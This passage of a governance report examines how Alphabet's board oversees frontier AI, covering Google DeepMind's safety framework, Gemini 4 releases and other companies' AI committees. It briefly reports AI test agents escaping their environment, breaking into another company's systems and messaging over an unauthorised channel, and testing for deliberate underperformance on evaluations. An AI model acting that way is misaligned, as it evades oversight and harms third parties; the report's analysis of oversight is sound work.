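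The study did not test whether experts change what companies do. Woerner's *Digitally Savvy Boards* comes closer to testing this. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology searched the biographies of 28,779 directors at 2,788 US companies with revenue above $1 billion for 162 words connected with AI and other new technologies. They called a board "digitally and AI savvy" if at least three of its directors had such a background, and 26% of boards qualified.

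These companies' average return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' capital) was 10.9 percentage points above their industry average, while the other companies' was 3.8 points below theirs. In an earlier study, the researchers had found no benefit from having only one or two knowledgeable directors. One board chair told them that two such directors "talked mostly to each other", but that a third made technology part of every conversation.

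The findings don't show that the directors caused the higher returns. Successful companies may find it easier to recruit such directors. The researchers had also updated their list of words. With the list from their 2019 study, 72% of boards qualified and the link with performance disappeared. Woerner concludes that the older skills had become standard. Profitable companies may also be quicker to put fashionable words in their directors' biographies.

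Neither study measured safety, and a company that released a dangerous model early could earn a high return on equity for years. The most relevant result, which Tufford and colleagues cite from Hasija and others (2025), is that companies had less misconduct when their lead independent director combined expertise with independence, motivation and enough time. Misconduct is not the same as AI risk, but the finding suggests that knowledge is most useful in a director who is also free to act on it.

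### Long tenure and outside roles

Alphabet's seven independent directors had served for an average of about 15 years when they stood for re-election in 2026. Shriram had served for 28 years, Doerr for 27 and Hennessy for 22. The newest, Chávez, joined in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT.

These long-serving directors have seen managers' forecasts succeed and fail, and they know the founders well enough to speak frankly. But they have also spent decades backing the same people, usually with excellent results, which makes it harder for them to believe that the founders may be wrong this time. Doerr also has a financial reason for loyalty, since a trust he helps run owns more than 22 million Class B shares.

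Knowledge of AI also goes out of date. Investors who discussed the MSCI study thought a director's expertise when they join mattered less than whether the board keeps learning. Alphabet's board could keep up through regular briefings or by recruiting someone who has worked on recent models.

All of the directors are within Alphabet's limit of four public company boards, counting Alphabet's own. MSCI is stricter and considers a director on four boards to have too little time. Ferguson, who leads two committees at Alphabet, also sits on the boards of the glassmaker Corning and the payments company Klarna, and is chief investment officer of a venture capital firm.

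Some directors have outside roles that keep them in touch with AI but also give them an interest in its growth. Arnold is a director of Generate Biomedicines, which uses AI to design drugs, and advises Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment. Washington helps run Salesforce, which sells AI tools. None of the outside roles would give a director a professional reason to argue for slower AI development, though these interests are not evidence of bias.

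Stanford also appears in the official biography of every director except Ferguson, the chair of the Risk Committee. Hennessy holds a post there named after the Shriram family. Shriram and Washington are both directors of Stanford Health Care, while Arnold and Doerr advise the university's Doerr School of Sustainability. Chávez sits on the medical school's board of fellows, and Page, Brin and Pichai all have Stanford degrees. These ties don't affect independence under Nasdaq's rules, but they could make it socially harder to oppose a colleague.

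## Whether the board reviews decisions about frontier models

Under Google's published procedures, management decides whether to release a Gemini model, and a Google DeepMind body called the Launch Review forum approves releases. Some of Alphabet's directors sit on an advisory group, the AGI Futures Council, but it has no stated power over releases. Google's published rules for dangerous models do not mention the board. The directors may discuss releases in private, but no known public record shows them approving, delaying or stopping one.

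### Where a director could be involved

The table covers a frontier model from its budget to its public use. The middle column shows who decides, as far as Google or Alphabet has disclosed.

| Stage | Who decides | What a director could do |
|---|---|---|
| Budget for chips and data centres | Management, while the board oversees long-term investments | Approve the budget or attach conditions |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Google DeepMind's staff, sometimes with outside testers | Read the results |
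| Response to a danger threshold | Not disclosed | Receive an alert, or approve the response |
| Acceptance of the remaining risk | An unnamed "governance function" | Hear an appeal from safety staff |
| Release of the model | The Launch Review forum | Approve, delay or stop the release |
| Use in Search and other products | Separate reviews of each application | Set limits on sensitive uses |
| Monitoring after release | Google's staff | Receive incident reports, or order a withdrawal |

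Budgeting is the only stage with a documented link to the board. At every other stage, directors would become involved because a manager chose to tell them or because one of them asked.

### The Launch Review forum and the executives responsible

According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), its annual account of responsible AI, Google DeepMind reviews model launches at the forum, which "approves model releases". The report gives no other details about the forum. Google does not list the members or explain how they vote, so outsiders cannot tell whether a safety specialist can block a launch or only object to it.

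The forum's approval covers the model but not everything Google builds with it. Other reviewers decide whether an application, such as an AI feature in Search, can launch. Directors would therefore need reports from both processes to know how a new Gemini model would reach the public.

Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) states that "executive reviewers" with expertise in responsible AI made launch decisions, weighing test results, safeguards and risks. The 2026 report names a forum instead, but the same people may still be doing this work. Neither report describes a role for directors in launch decisions.

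Other management bodies may also influence these decisions. Google's *Our approach to making AI helpful for everyone* mentions a Responsibility and Safety Council that works on the safety of its robots. Google (2025) told the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that collects reports from AI developers, that outside testers' results go periodically to "governance groups". That phrase could refer to the council, the forum or both.

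As head of Google DeepMind, Kavukcuoglu has the most direct responsibility for Gemini and oversees frontier research and the Gemini app, according to Pichai and Hassabis. The senior managers for safety include Helen King, vice president for responsibility at Google DeepMind, and Laurie Richardson, Google's vice president for trust and safety. *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026) says that the company's AI Principles guide its research, products and business decisions, but does not describe King's or Richardson's authority over a launch.

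If the forum answers to Kavukcuoglu, the executive who must deliver Gemini can also overrule the people who want to delay it. Their next appeal would be to Pichai, who is a director, but he would be deciding as chief executive, so this would not be a board review.

### The AGI Futures Council

The AGI Futures Council is the only named AI governance body on which Google says Alphabet directors sit. Its other members are senior managers at Google. The council considers the long-term opportunities, risks and effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks.

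Google doesn't name the council's members or say when the council started. Its 2025 report doesn't mention the council when describing how Google governs AI, so the company either created it during the following year or did not disclose it earlier.

The missing names matter because Pichai and Brin are directors who already work on Google's AI. If they are the only directors on the council, it gives no independent director more contact with that work. If Arnold or Hennessy is a member, at least one independent director can regularly question senior managers about AGI outside formal board meetings.

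According to the 2026 report, the council discusses how to spread the benefits of AGI, priorities for technical safety and security, ambitious scientific projects, and agreement on national and international standards. It then offers "perspectives and recommendations" to the board and management. It might recommend that Google never publish the weights of a model that can design a virus. Anyone who has a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can run it. But the recommendation would not be binding unless the board or management adopted it, and Google does not promise that either will respond.

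The council therefore has no documented power to approve or stop a release. A serious safety warning at one of its meetings could still count as notice to the directors under the Caremark test. However, shareholders might struggle to obtain its papers because the council is not a board committee.

### Who learns that a model is dangerous

The Frontier Safety Framework contains Google DeepMind's rules for testing models for dangerous capabilities and responding to the results. The latest known version, 3.1, is Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April. It covers four areas:

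- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour
- AI that speeds up AI research or undermines human control.

In each area, the framework sets at least one critical capability level, the point at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. A slightly lower alert threshold indicates that a model may soon reach that level. Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels, which mark a danger of significant but not severe harm.

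Suppose a new Gemini model reaches the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Under the framework, Google would proceed as follows:

1. Staff estimate how close the model is to the critical level and draw up a response plan, consulting experts inside and outside the company "as needed". If the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, they may simply reset the alert threshold.
2. If the model has reached the critical level, staff add safeguards, test them and write a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.
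3. The "appropriate governance function" decides whether to accept that argument. Google may not release the model externally until it does.
4. After the release, staff monitor how people use the model. If they learn something that materially changes the safety case, they submit it for another review.

Google DeepMind does not define the governance function. The term may refer to the Launch Review forum, since that forum approves releases, or to a more senior council. The framework covers governance in one paragraph, which states that Google has clearly allocated responsibilities "across all levels of the organization" and has procedures for escalating problems. Those procedures might include escalation to the board, but Google does not publish them.

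*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the new tracked levels and stronger security but criticises this paragraph for leaving out who makes which decision, who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree. Readers need these details to tell whether the board is involved.

The framework never mentions the board. Its closest reference is to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", which are to review updates to the framework and an assessment of how well Google has followed it. Google must carry out this assessment at least once a year. The Risk Committee would be a sensible body to receive it, because the assessment could show that Google had broken its own rules. But the committee would be reviewing the rules and Google's compliance with them, and would not necessarily see the results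 for any particular model.

Under the framework, if a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google aims, but does not commit, to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities. The framework includes no similar aim to inform Alphabet's directors. One of the critical levels describes a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same cost. No provision requires anyone to tell the board about such a model, even though it would probably be among the most important developments in the company's history.

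### Earlier versions and California's law

The first version of the framework, in May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. In February 2025 Google DeepMind added rules for models that might deceive the people overseeing them.

Under the framework's second version, management bodies would review and approve the response plan when a model reached an alert threshold. These included bodies such as an AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. None of the three is a board committee, but the Trust and Compliance Council now supports the Risk Committee under the antitrust settlement, so a warning that reached the council would be one step from the directors. The current version, 3.1, names none of them, even though Google DeepMind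 lists a description of its governance structure among the improvements. The councils may still do the same work, but readers can no longer confirm it from the framework.

California's SB 53 requires Google to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, its internal governance practices, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025). Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate documents to meet their legal obligations, but the GovAI commentary found no sign that Google had done so. The Frontier Safety Framework therefore appears to serve as both Google's general safety policy and its framework under California law.

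Google would therefore probably violate SB 53 if it released a model that had reached a critical level before the governance function accepted the remaining risk. But Google can choose who makes up that function. Either a board committee or a group of vice presidents would fit the published text.

The GovAI commentary also notes that the new version refers to "Google", while earlier versions referred to "Google DeepMind". The change is consistent with treating Google as the developer under SB 53. Under that law, employee safety reports go to the developer's directors, but the change does not settle whether they must go to Alphabet's board.

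### The release of Gemini 4

Google released two Gemini 4 models to the public in the autumn of 2026. It gave Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*) and released it generally on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the stronger Carbon model on 28 October and described its cybersecurity abilities as state of the art. Developers, businesses and consumers could use Carbon from 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

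Carbon is the latest major release, but Argon is the more useful example because it has a detailed safety report and no equivalent is known for Carbon. Google may regard the two as versions of one model, which the framework allows if their basic abilities come mainly from the same training run. Google would then need a full new assessment only if Carbon had gained abilities that could undermine the earlier conclusion about risk.

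Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers all four areas of the framework: three kinds of misuse (weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation) and loss of control. The testers assessed Argon against critical levels in every area, and also against tracked levels for loss of control. They checked whether users could get around its safeguards against cyberattacks and against chemical and biological harm. They also considered whether Argon might recognise a test and deliberately underperform, which would make a dangerous model look safe. Independent testers examined the model for each kind of misuse.

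The testers found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, but they also found that AI was beginning to automate some parts of the work, with humans still involved. Both findings deserve directors' attention because they bear on the framework's most serious thresholds, and a director who saw only the first would miss the trend toward automation.

According to Google's general description of its process, the Launch Review forum would have approved Argon's release. A list of tests does not show who attended that review or whether any director saw the results beforehand. Google's case study of Gemini 3, the previous generation, also leaves the board's role unclear. In it, Google refers to a report on "why we ultimately deemed it safe to deploy" and credits the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers. It does not mention Alphabet's directors, and "we" could mean anyone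 from the safety team to the chief executive.

The framework lets Google skip the full capability assessment for a small, low-risk deployment, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the governance function first finds the remaining risk acceptable even assuming the model has reached a danger threshold. It is uncertain whether Google used this exception for Argon's early release to partners. If it did, Google made its first decision to let outsiders use the model before it had the full results, and a rule that involved directors only at general release would not have covered that decision.

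An earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached the framework's alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a page in an archive that tracks companies' published policies. Staff would therefore have had to assess the risk and draw up a response plan. The framework did not require them to tell the Risk Committee, although directors need to know in advance about a product that may soon be dangerous.

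Carbon's general release came six weeks after Argon reached its first partners, so both launches could have happened between two regular meetings of the Risk Committee.

### The 2025 change to the AI Principles

On 4 February 2025 Google removed from its AI Principles a list of applications that it had promised in 2018 not to pursue. The list included weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and technologies likely to cause overall harm. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, announced the new text and argued that democracies should lead AI development.

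The revised principles still commit Google to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but they replace the old prohibitions with judgment. According to the 2025 progress report, Google pursues AI projects whose likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". A manager who proposes a weapon can now argue that the benefits are large enough, whereas under the old list the manager would have had to get the policy changed.

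The change to the principles was a decision about what kind of company Google should be, and directors could debate it without technical knowledge. The Audit and Compliance Committee had a clear reason to consider it, because its charter still covered civil and human rights at the time. The directors presumably knew the old text, since the managers who briefed them on AI worked on implementing the principles.

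Even so, there is no known evidence that the committee reviewed the change or that the board voted on it. Executives announced it, and nothing in Alphabet's governance documents reserves decisions about the AI Principles for the board. The board may have discussed the change at length or learned of it after management had decided.

### Approval of AI spending

Alphabet spent about $91 billion on capital projects in 2025. In February 2026 it forecast spending of $175 billion to $185 billion for the year, mainly on servers and data centres. These amounts are large enough to affect the whole company, so the board is more likely to be involved in decisions about this spending than in a single model release.

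The best public evidence is a sentence in Hennessy's letter at the front of Alphabet's *2025 Proxy Statement*. He wrote that the directors work with Pichai and the management team to oversee the company's "strategic direction and long-term investments". This supports the claim that the board oversees AI spending, but not that it approves the budget, because directors can oversee spending by reviewing a plan that management has already adopted.

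Alphabet publicly attributes some financial decisions to its board. In April 2025, for example, it disclosed that the board had authorised up to $70 billion in further share buybacks. Directors who vote on buybacks probably also vote on, or at least debate, a capital budget of similar size. Alphabet has not told shareholders what questions, if any, directors ask about that budget.

Setting the budget is also a decision about frontier models, since it limits how much computing power Google DeepMind can use to train them. The directors could use the budget to influence safety without reviewing individual releases, for instance by approving a new data centre on condition that the safety team receives a fixed share of its capacity for testing. No known document shows the board setting such a condition.

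### What the evidence supports

The table sorts the main claims about the board's involvement by the evidence for them.

| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Management approves releases of Gemini models | Documented | Google assigns approval to the Launch Review forum |
| Some directors discuss the long-term risks of AGI with managers | Documented | Google describes the membership and purpose of the AGI Futures Council |
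| The board oversees long-term investments | Documented | Hennessy's 2025 letter |
| The board approves the budget for AI infrastructure | Plausible but undocumented | The sums are very large, and the board authorises buybacks |
| Directors see dangerous-capability results before a major release | Plausible but undocumented | Pichai could share them, but no published rule requires it |
| The Risk Committee reviews changes to the Frontier Safety Framework | Plausible but undocumented | "Corporate governance bodies" may include it |
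| The board considered the change to the AI Principles | Plausible but undocumented | A committee's charter covered human rights at the time |
| Every Gemini release needs the board's approval | Contradicted | The forum approves releases |
| The AGI Futures Council can veto a release | Contradicted | Google describes its role as advisory |
| No director has any part in AI governance | Contradicted | Directors sit on the council |

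Board papers are confidential, so the undocumented claims may all be true. A single set of minutes could confirm any of them, but showing that the directors were never involved would require several years of minutes.

### The case for leaving releases to management

Managers can decide faster than the board and know more about the models. The people responsible for Gemini 4 had six weeks to assess two models for several kinds of danger. Few of the directors have the background to review that work properly, and a hurried board vote would delay the decision without adding much scrutiny.

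Voting on releases could also make the directors worse at oversight. Suppose the Risk Committee approves a model and criminals later use it for a major attack. The committee would then have to judge whether its own decision was a mistake. Directors would find it easier to criticise the release if they had left the choice to management.

Many releases are also partly reversible. Google runs most Gemini models on its own computers, so it can tighten a safeguard, suspend accounts or withdraw the model. It often releases a product to a small group before expanding access. Managers therefore have a chance to correct mistakes, although they cannot undo an attack that has already happened.

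Finally, independent specialists may be better than directors at checking safety claims. In a 2026 paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, Google proposed that an outside standards body verify developers' safety practices before release. Such a body could employ full-time experts, which a board committee cannot easily do. But it would check practices against a standard, and someone at Alphabet would still have to decide how much risk the company should take.

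### The case for board review of the riskiest releases

The argument for involving the directors is most persuasive for that last decision. The framework describes risk acceptance as partly subjective and tells staff to balance "safety with innovation". When judging a model that could be misused, they may consider whether competitors already offer similar models with weaker safeguards, since Google's release would then add less danger. They may also accept weaker security for a model's weights if they think the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks. These are choices about what Alphabet is willing to be responsible for, and boards routinely make such choices about other risks.

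The managers who now make decisions about frontier models are also under pressure to release them. When Pichai told staff about Kavukcuoglu's new job, he said Google DeepMind had to "continue to move fast". Somebody who isn't responsible for the launch should therefore examine the most dangerous cases.

According to critics, Google has released at least one leading model without meeting its public commitments. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Gemini 2.5 Pro had been available since late March without the safety report that Google had promised to publish for its major models. Google called the release experimental and published a short model card later in April. A board rule against selling leading models without their safety reports would have prevented this.

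The board could limit its role to a few cases:

- **Notice at the alert threshold.** Management would tell the Risk Committee within a few days, and before any release, when a model reached an alert threshold. The committee would not have to vote.
- **A vote at the critical level.** The committee would have to approve the first release outside Google of any model that had reached a critical capability level, including a release to selected partners.
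- **A vote on irreversible releases.** The committee would also have to approve the publication of a model's weights if the model had reached even an alert threshold.
- **A right of appeal.** If the head of safety opposed a release and management wanted to proceed, the committee would hear from both before deciding.

Under this rule, Gemini 3.1 Pro's cyberattack risk would have required a notice but not a vote. Most of the smaller models would probably never reach the committee. This kind of board involvement has a precedent, since OpenAI has given a board committee the power to delay a release.

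Under the rule, managers could still avoid a vote by concluding that a model was just below the critical level, and the committee would depend on the managers' own tests to check that conclusion. An independent expert reporting to the committee would reduce this problem. The committee's three members might also approve whatever Pichai recommended. That would be harder to prevent, but the minutes would at least record that the directors had received the warning and what they decided to do about it.

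## How other companies assign AI oversight

A company can leave AI risk to its full board, add it to an existing committee's charter, or create a committee dedicated to AI or safety. Alphabet relies mainly on its full board. Microsoft and Meta name AI in a committee's charter, while OpenAI and Anthropic have board committees for safety. OpenAI's committee has explicit power to halt a model's release, and its chair has testified that the committee formally asked for delays twice.

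### Leaving AI to the full board

The best reason for the full board to oversee AI is that AI affects nearly everything a company like Alphabet does. The models it builds new data centres for might also help a criminal attack a power grid. If a committee oversaw the dangers instead, the directors who set the strategy might hear little about them.

When ten directors share a duty, the usual failure is that none of them gives it full attention. No director has to prepare more thoroughly than the others, and the board must divide its time among AI risk, acquisitions, earnings and lawsuits. The minutes of such a board would mention AI mainly in presentations on strategy and spending, and would record few questions about test results. Outsiders would see frequent assurances about strategy but would not know which director to ask about safety.

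Alphabet's arrangement is closest to keeping AI with the full board, since its Risk Committee deals with AI only "as needed". According to Wenger's *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses*, the defence contractor Lockheed Martin also keeps AI with its full board but is more specific about what its committees do. One committee deals with AI in finance and accounting, another with AI in classified programmes, and a third oversees a plan that includes training AI developers in ethical principles.

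Directors may also have a personal reason to prefer that the full board oversee AI. Katz and McIntosh (2024), in *Corporate Governance Update*, point out that assigning AI to a committee makes its members "publicly and individually accountable" for failures. Shareholders could then campaign against those directors or sue them. Katz and McIntosh, who write for a corporate law firm, suggest that boards worried about this take it into account. Shareholders, however, would benefit from knowing whom to hold responsible. Giving the duty to the full board may not protect directors much, since the November 2026 lawsuit over Google's training data named all ten Alphabet directors.

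### Adding AI to an existing committee

Adding AI to an existing committee's charter creates a definite duty and takes little setup, because the committee already has members, a schedule and managers who report to it. Shareholders who obtain its minutes can check whether it did the work.

Microsoft assigns AI oversight to its board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. Under its charter, the committee helps the board oversee policies, programmes and risks concerning "responsible artificial intelligence", wording that was still on Microsoft's website in July 2026. All the members are independent, according to Microsoft's *Board Committees* page. But the committee also covers the environment, privacy, digital safety, antitrust, trade and national security, so it could follow its charter and still spend very little time on AI.

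Meta's Audit & Privacy Committee has overseen product compliance, including for "generative AI", since 1 June 2025, under the *Charter of the Audit & Privacy Committee* (2025). Meta still described the committee as responsible for product compliance in August 2026. Many accounts are out of date and say that the Privacy and Product Compliance Committee oversees AI. The *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter* (2024) assigned that committee product compliance in "Artificial Intelligence development and implementation".

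The new wording is narrower, because it covers only generative AI and no longer mentions development. The committee's duty is still to oversee compliance, so it would clearly be responsible if a Meta chatbot broke a child safety law, but less clearly so if Meta planned to release a model that was legal but could help somebody make a weapon. The same directors also supervise Meta's accounts, auditors and tax policies, whereas Alphabet gave audit and compliance work to separate committees in October 2025.

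Meta's charter is much more demanding about privacy than about generative AI, because of an order from the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency. Every quarter the committee must meet an independent assessor of the privacy programme without management present. Managers can't remove the employee responsible for the programme unless a majority of the committee agrees. The charter has no similar provisions for generative AI. A board that wanted to oversee AI seriously could copy the privacy provisions, for example by having an outside tester meet the directors privately every quarter.

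Meta's Risk & Strategy Committee probably oversees another part of AI risk. Under the *Charter of the Risk & Strategy Committee* (2025), it reviews plans for technology and products and advises the board on balancing growth against risk. That could include a decision to build a more dangerous model, but the charter does not mention AI. It also does not require the members to be independent.

An existing committee that takes on AI may run out of time for it, or may treat it as a branch of legal compliance. If it treats AI as compliance, its agenda would include new AI laws and lawsuits but not tests for dangerous capabilities, and it would hear from lawyers more often than from the people who test models.

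Amazon may belong in this group, but the evidence is from 2024. That year the AFL-CIO, a federation of American trade unions, proposed a new committee of independent directors on the human rights risks of AI. According to Katz and McIntosh, Amazon replied that its existing risk oversight committees already covered AI. That does not show that any committee's charter named AI, then or now. Amazon added that no peer had a board committee "dedicated solely to risks arising from AI". That argument is harder to make now that OpenAI and Anthropic both have safety committees.

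### Creating a dedicated committee

A dedicated committee gives a few directors the time and duty to understand AI risk, and gives the company a reason to recruit people who already understand it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the clearest example. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon. Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and has evaluated frontier models for the US government, according to the OpenAI Foundation. None of the three members of Alphabet's Risk Committee has comparable experience.

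The committee's powers have grown. Until September 2024 it could only make recommendations. That month, chief executive Sam Altman left the committee and it gained the authority to delay launches (Fortune, 2024). In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls the new corporation. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the committee belongs to the foundation's board and can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). In an interview published by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee's remit covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", not only threats to humanity's existence.

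Two other features make the committee stronger than anything at Alphabet. When directors of OpenAI's business decide safety matters, they must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, but Kolter and Christiano have no vote there.

Even so, a dedicated committee with strong powers on paper can fail if it becomes isolated and hears about problems too late to use them. A report by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of advocates critical of OpenAI's restructuring, describes an incident that may be an example. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible. The agents had been exchanging messages through an unauthorised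 channel since May, and some employees had noticed but did not understand the significance.

It is not known whether anyone told the committee about these earlier warnings. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee its investigation. The committee's members are all part-time, and the advocates found no public evidence that it has its own staff. The incident also happened before release, when the power to halt a launch is of little use. The committee's remit includes model development, but it can act on a problem in testing only if someone reports it. Other signs of isolation would be members learning of incidents from the press, or the rest of the board no longer asking about AI because they see it as someone else's job.

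Anthropic has both a safety committee and an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It created the trust because it thought that becoming a public benefit corporation would not by itself make directors accountable to the public. The trustees have no financial interest in the company and can elect a majority of its directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

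The safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board helps oversee the safety and security of models, but managers make most of the decisions. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model's risk assessment and the resulting plan are adequate (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*). The main exception is that both the board and the trust must approve the risk report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its systems add little to the risk that other companies' AI already creates.

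Alphabet could copy this rule without changing its legal structure. Google's Frontier Safety Framework also lets staff consider whether competitors already offer similar models with weaker safeguards, but it does not require them to take that argument to the board. Managers at every company will find the argument tempting, and if all of them accept it, each can release a dangerous model because the others have.

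The case for a dedicated AI committee at Alphabet is weaker than OpenAI's example might suggest. The same three directors make up Alphabet's Audit Committee and its Risk Committee. If they also formed the AI committee, it would add another agenda but no expertise. A new committee could also make responsibility even less clear than it is now. Alphabet would gain most from an AI committee if it recruited at least one specialist and gave the committee a clear claim to the results. A subcommittee of the Risk Committee could do the same job if it met the same conditions.

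### Which boards can delay a release

Any of these boards could order management to hold a model back, because directors have authority over a company's executives. The table shows which boards have an explicit arrangement for doing so and whether directors are known to have used it.

| Company | Responsible directors | Explicit power over releases | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Full board; Risk Committee "as needed" | None known | None known |
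| Microsoft | Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee | None known | None known |
| Meta | Audit & Privacy Committee, for compliance of generative AI products | None in the charter | None known |
| Amazon | Committees that already oversee other risks (as of 2024) | None known | None known |
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Can halt any release on safety grounds | Two formal requests for delay, and other delays caused by questions |
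| Anthropic | Safety and risk committee; full board | Board and trust must approve certain risk reports | None known |

The evidence about OpenAI comes from Kolter's testimony in May 2026, in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". Many other times, it had asked for more information before its final review, which also led to a delay. Kolter said there was no pushback. He has an interest in presenting his committee as effective, but he was testifying in court, and Not For Private Gain accepts his account despite its criticism of OpenAI. The public does not know which models were involved or what worried the committee.

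Even at OpenAI, management normally decides whether to release a model. An internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It is unclear whether the committee was involved, so this should not count as a third formal delay.

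The role of Anthropic's board in an ordinary release is less certain. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement that release decisions go to the board.

Sharma argues that, besides the authority to pause a release, a company needs consequences for managers who go around the rules and enough money to survive the delay. He suggests that finance chiefs model a 90-day delay before approving a launch. Alphabet could probably survive a delay more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic because most of its revenue comes from advertising, so it has less financial excuse for not giving its directors that authority.

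### How many companies disclose board oversight of AI

Surveys differ widely on how many boards oversee AI. Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, reviewed the 2025 proxy statements of companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large US companies. It found that 54% disclosed board oversight of AI. Of those, 63% assigned the work to a committee, most often the audit or technology committee, and 37% to the full board, Wenger reports. So about a third of all the companies reviewed named a committee, and about a fifth relied on the full board, as Alphabet does.

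*Mind the Governance Gap* (2026), by ISS, another adviser to investors, gives a much lower figure. It found that 245 of 3,048 US companies, or 8%, disclosed board oversight of AI in January 2026.

Company size is probably the main reason for the gap. ISS's sample includes thousands of smaller companies that have faced less shareholder pressure and may use little AI. Both surveys could be right. If ISS counted the same 54 companies in the S&P 100, the rate among the rest of its sample would be about 6.5%.

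The figures for written AI policies support this explanation, because the rate falls as the sample widens even when the same firm does the counting. *Board Oversight of Cybersecurity & AI* (Jenkins, 2026) summarises the newer Glass Lewis results in the table.

| Sample | Surveyed by | Period | Board oversight of AI | AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 100 | Glass Lewis | 2025 | 54% | 45% |
| Russell 1000 (large and medium-sized US companies) | Glass Lewis | 2025 | – | About 15% |
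| Russell 1000 | Glass Lewis | Annual meetings to June 2026 | – | About 21% |
| 3,048 companies in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500 | ISS | January 2026 | 8% | 9% |
| Large European companies | Glass Lewis | 2026 | About 70% | Over 50% in continental Europe; over 40% in the UK |

The two firms may also define board oversight differently. Glass Lewis counted any disclosure that a committee or the full board oversees AI, and a stricter test could exclude companies that mention AI only in passing.

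All these figures measure what companies disclose, and a board may discuss AI much more or less than its company's proxy statement suggests. The figures also don't show how well a board oversees AI. Alphabet would count as a company with board oversight, even though it does not disclose whether its directors see safety test results.

In a 2024 survey by Glass Lewis, 65% of US investors thought every company should clearly disclose how its board oversees AI, and 49% wanted the duty written into a charter or similar document. Alphabet has disclosed its board's oversight of AI only in general terms and has not written the duty into any such document.

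### Whether AI users are a fair comparison

Most companies in these surveys use AI but do not build frontier models, so their risks differ from those of companies that do. Citigroup warns investors that AI could increase fraud and expose confidential data. Its Technology Committee reviews management's policies on generative AI, which is a sensible response to those risks. If an AI tool proves unreliable, the bank can usually stop using it or switch suppliers.

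Google supplies AI models to others, so a dangerous capability in Gemini could reach a very large number of customers at once, and most of the people harmed might have no connection with Alphabet. Alphabet's directors therefore have to consider what strangers might do with a model, which a bank's directors rarely need to do. Alphabet's board needs to do more to oversee AI than the average large company's board does.

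The oversight practices of companies that use AI are still a useful minimum for Alphabet, which also uses AI in its own operations. It would be odd for a company that builds frontier models to assign oversight less clearly than a bank that buys them.

OpenAI and Anthropic are closer comparisons, but their structures are unusual. OpenAI agreed to several of its safeguards so that state attorneys general would allow it to restructure, and both companies have a legal duty to pursue a public benefit. Neither has a search engine or a large advertising business for its directors to oversee. Alphabet could reasonably argue that a structure designed for an AI laboratory would not suit a company with so many other businesses.

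Like Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are large, varied businesses that develop AI models, and both mention AI in a committee charter. Neither charter is especially demanding, so Alphabet could match them with a short amendment.

### Whether the choice of structure affects safety

Kolter's testimony is the most direct evidence that a committee can change what a company does. It shows that a committee with the power to delay a release will sometimes use that power, but it doesn't show that the delays prevented harm. Management might have found the same problems without the committee.

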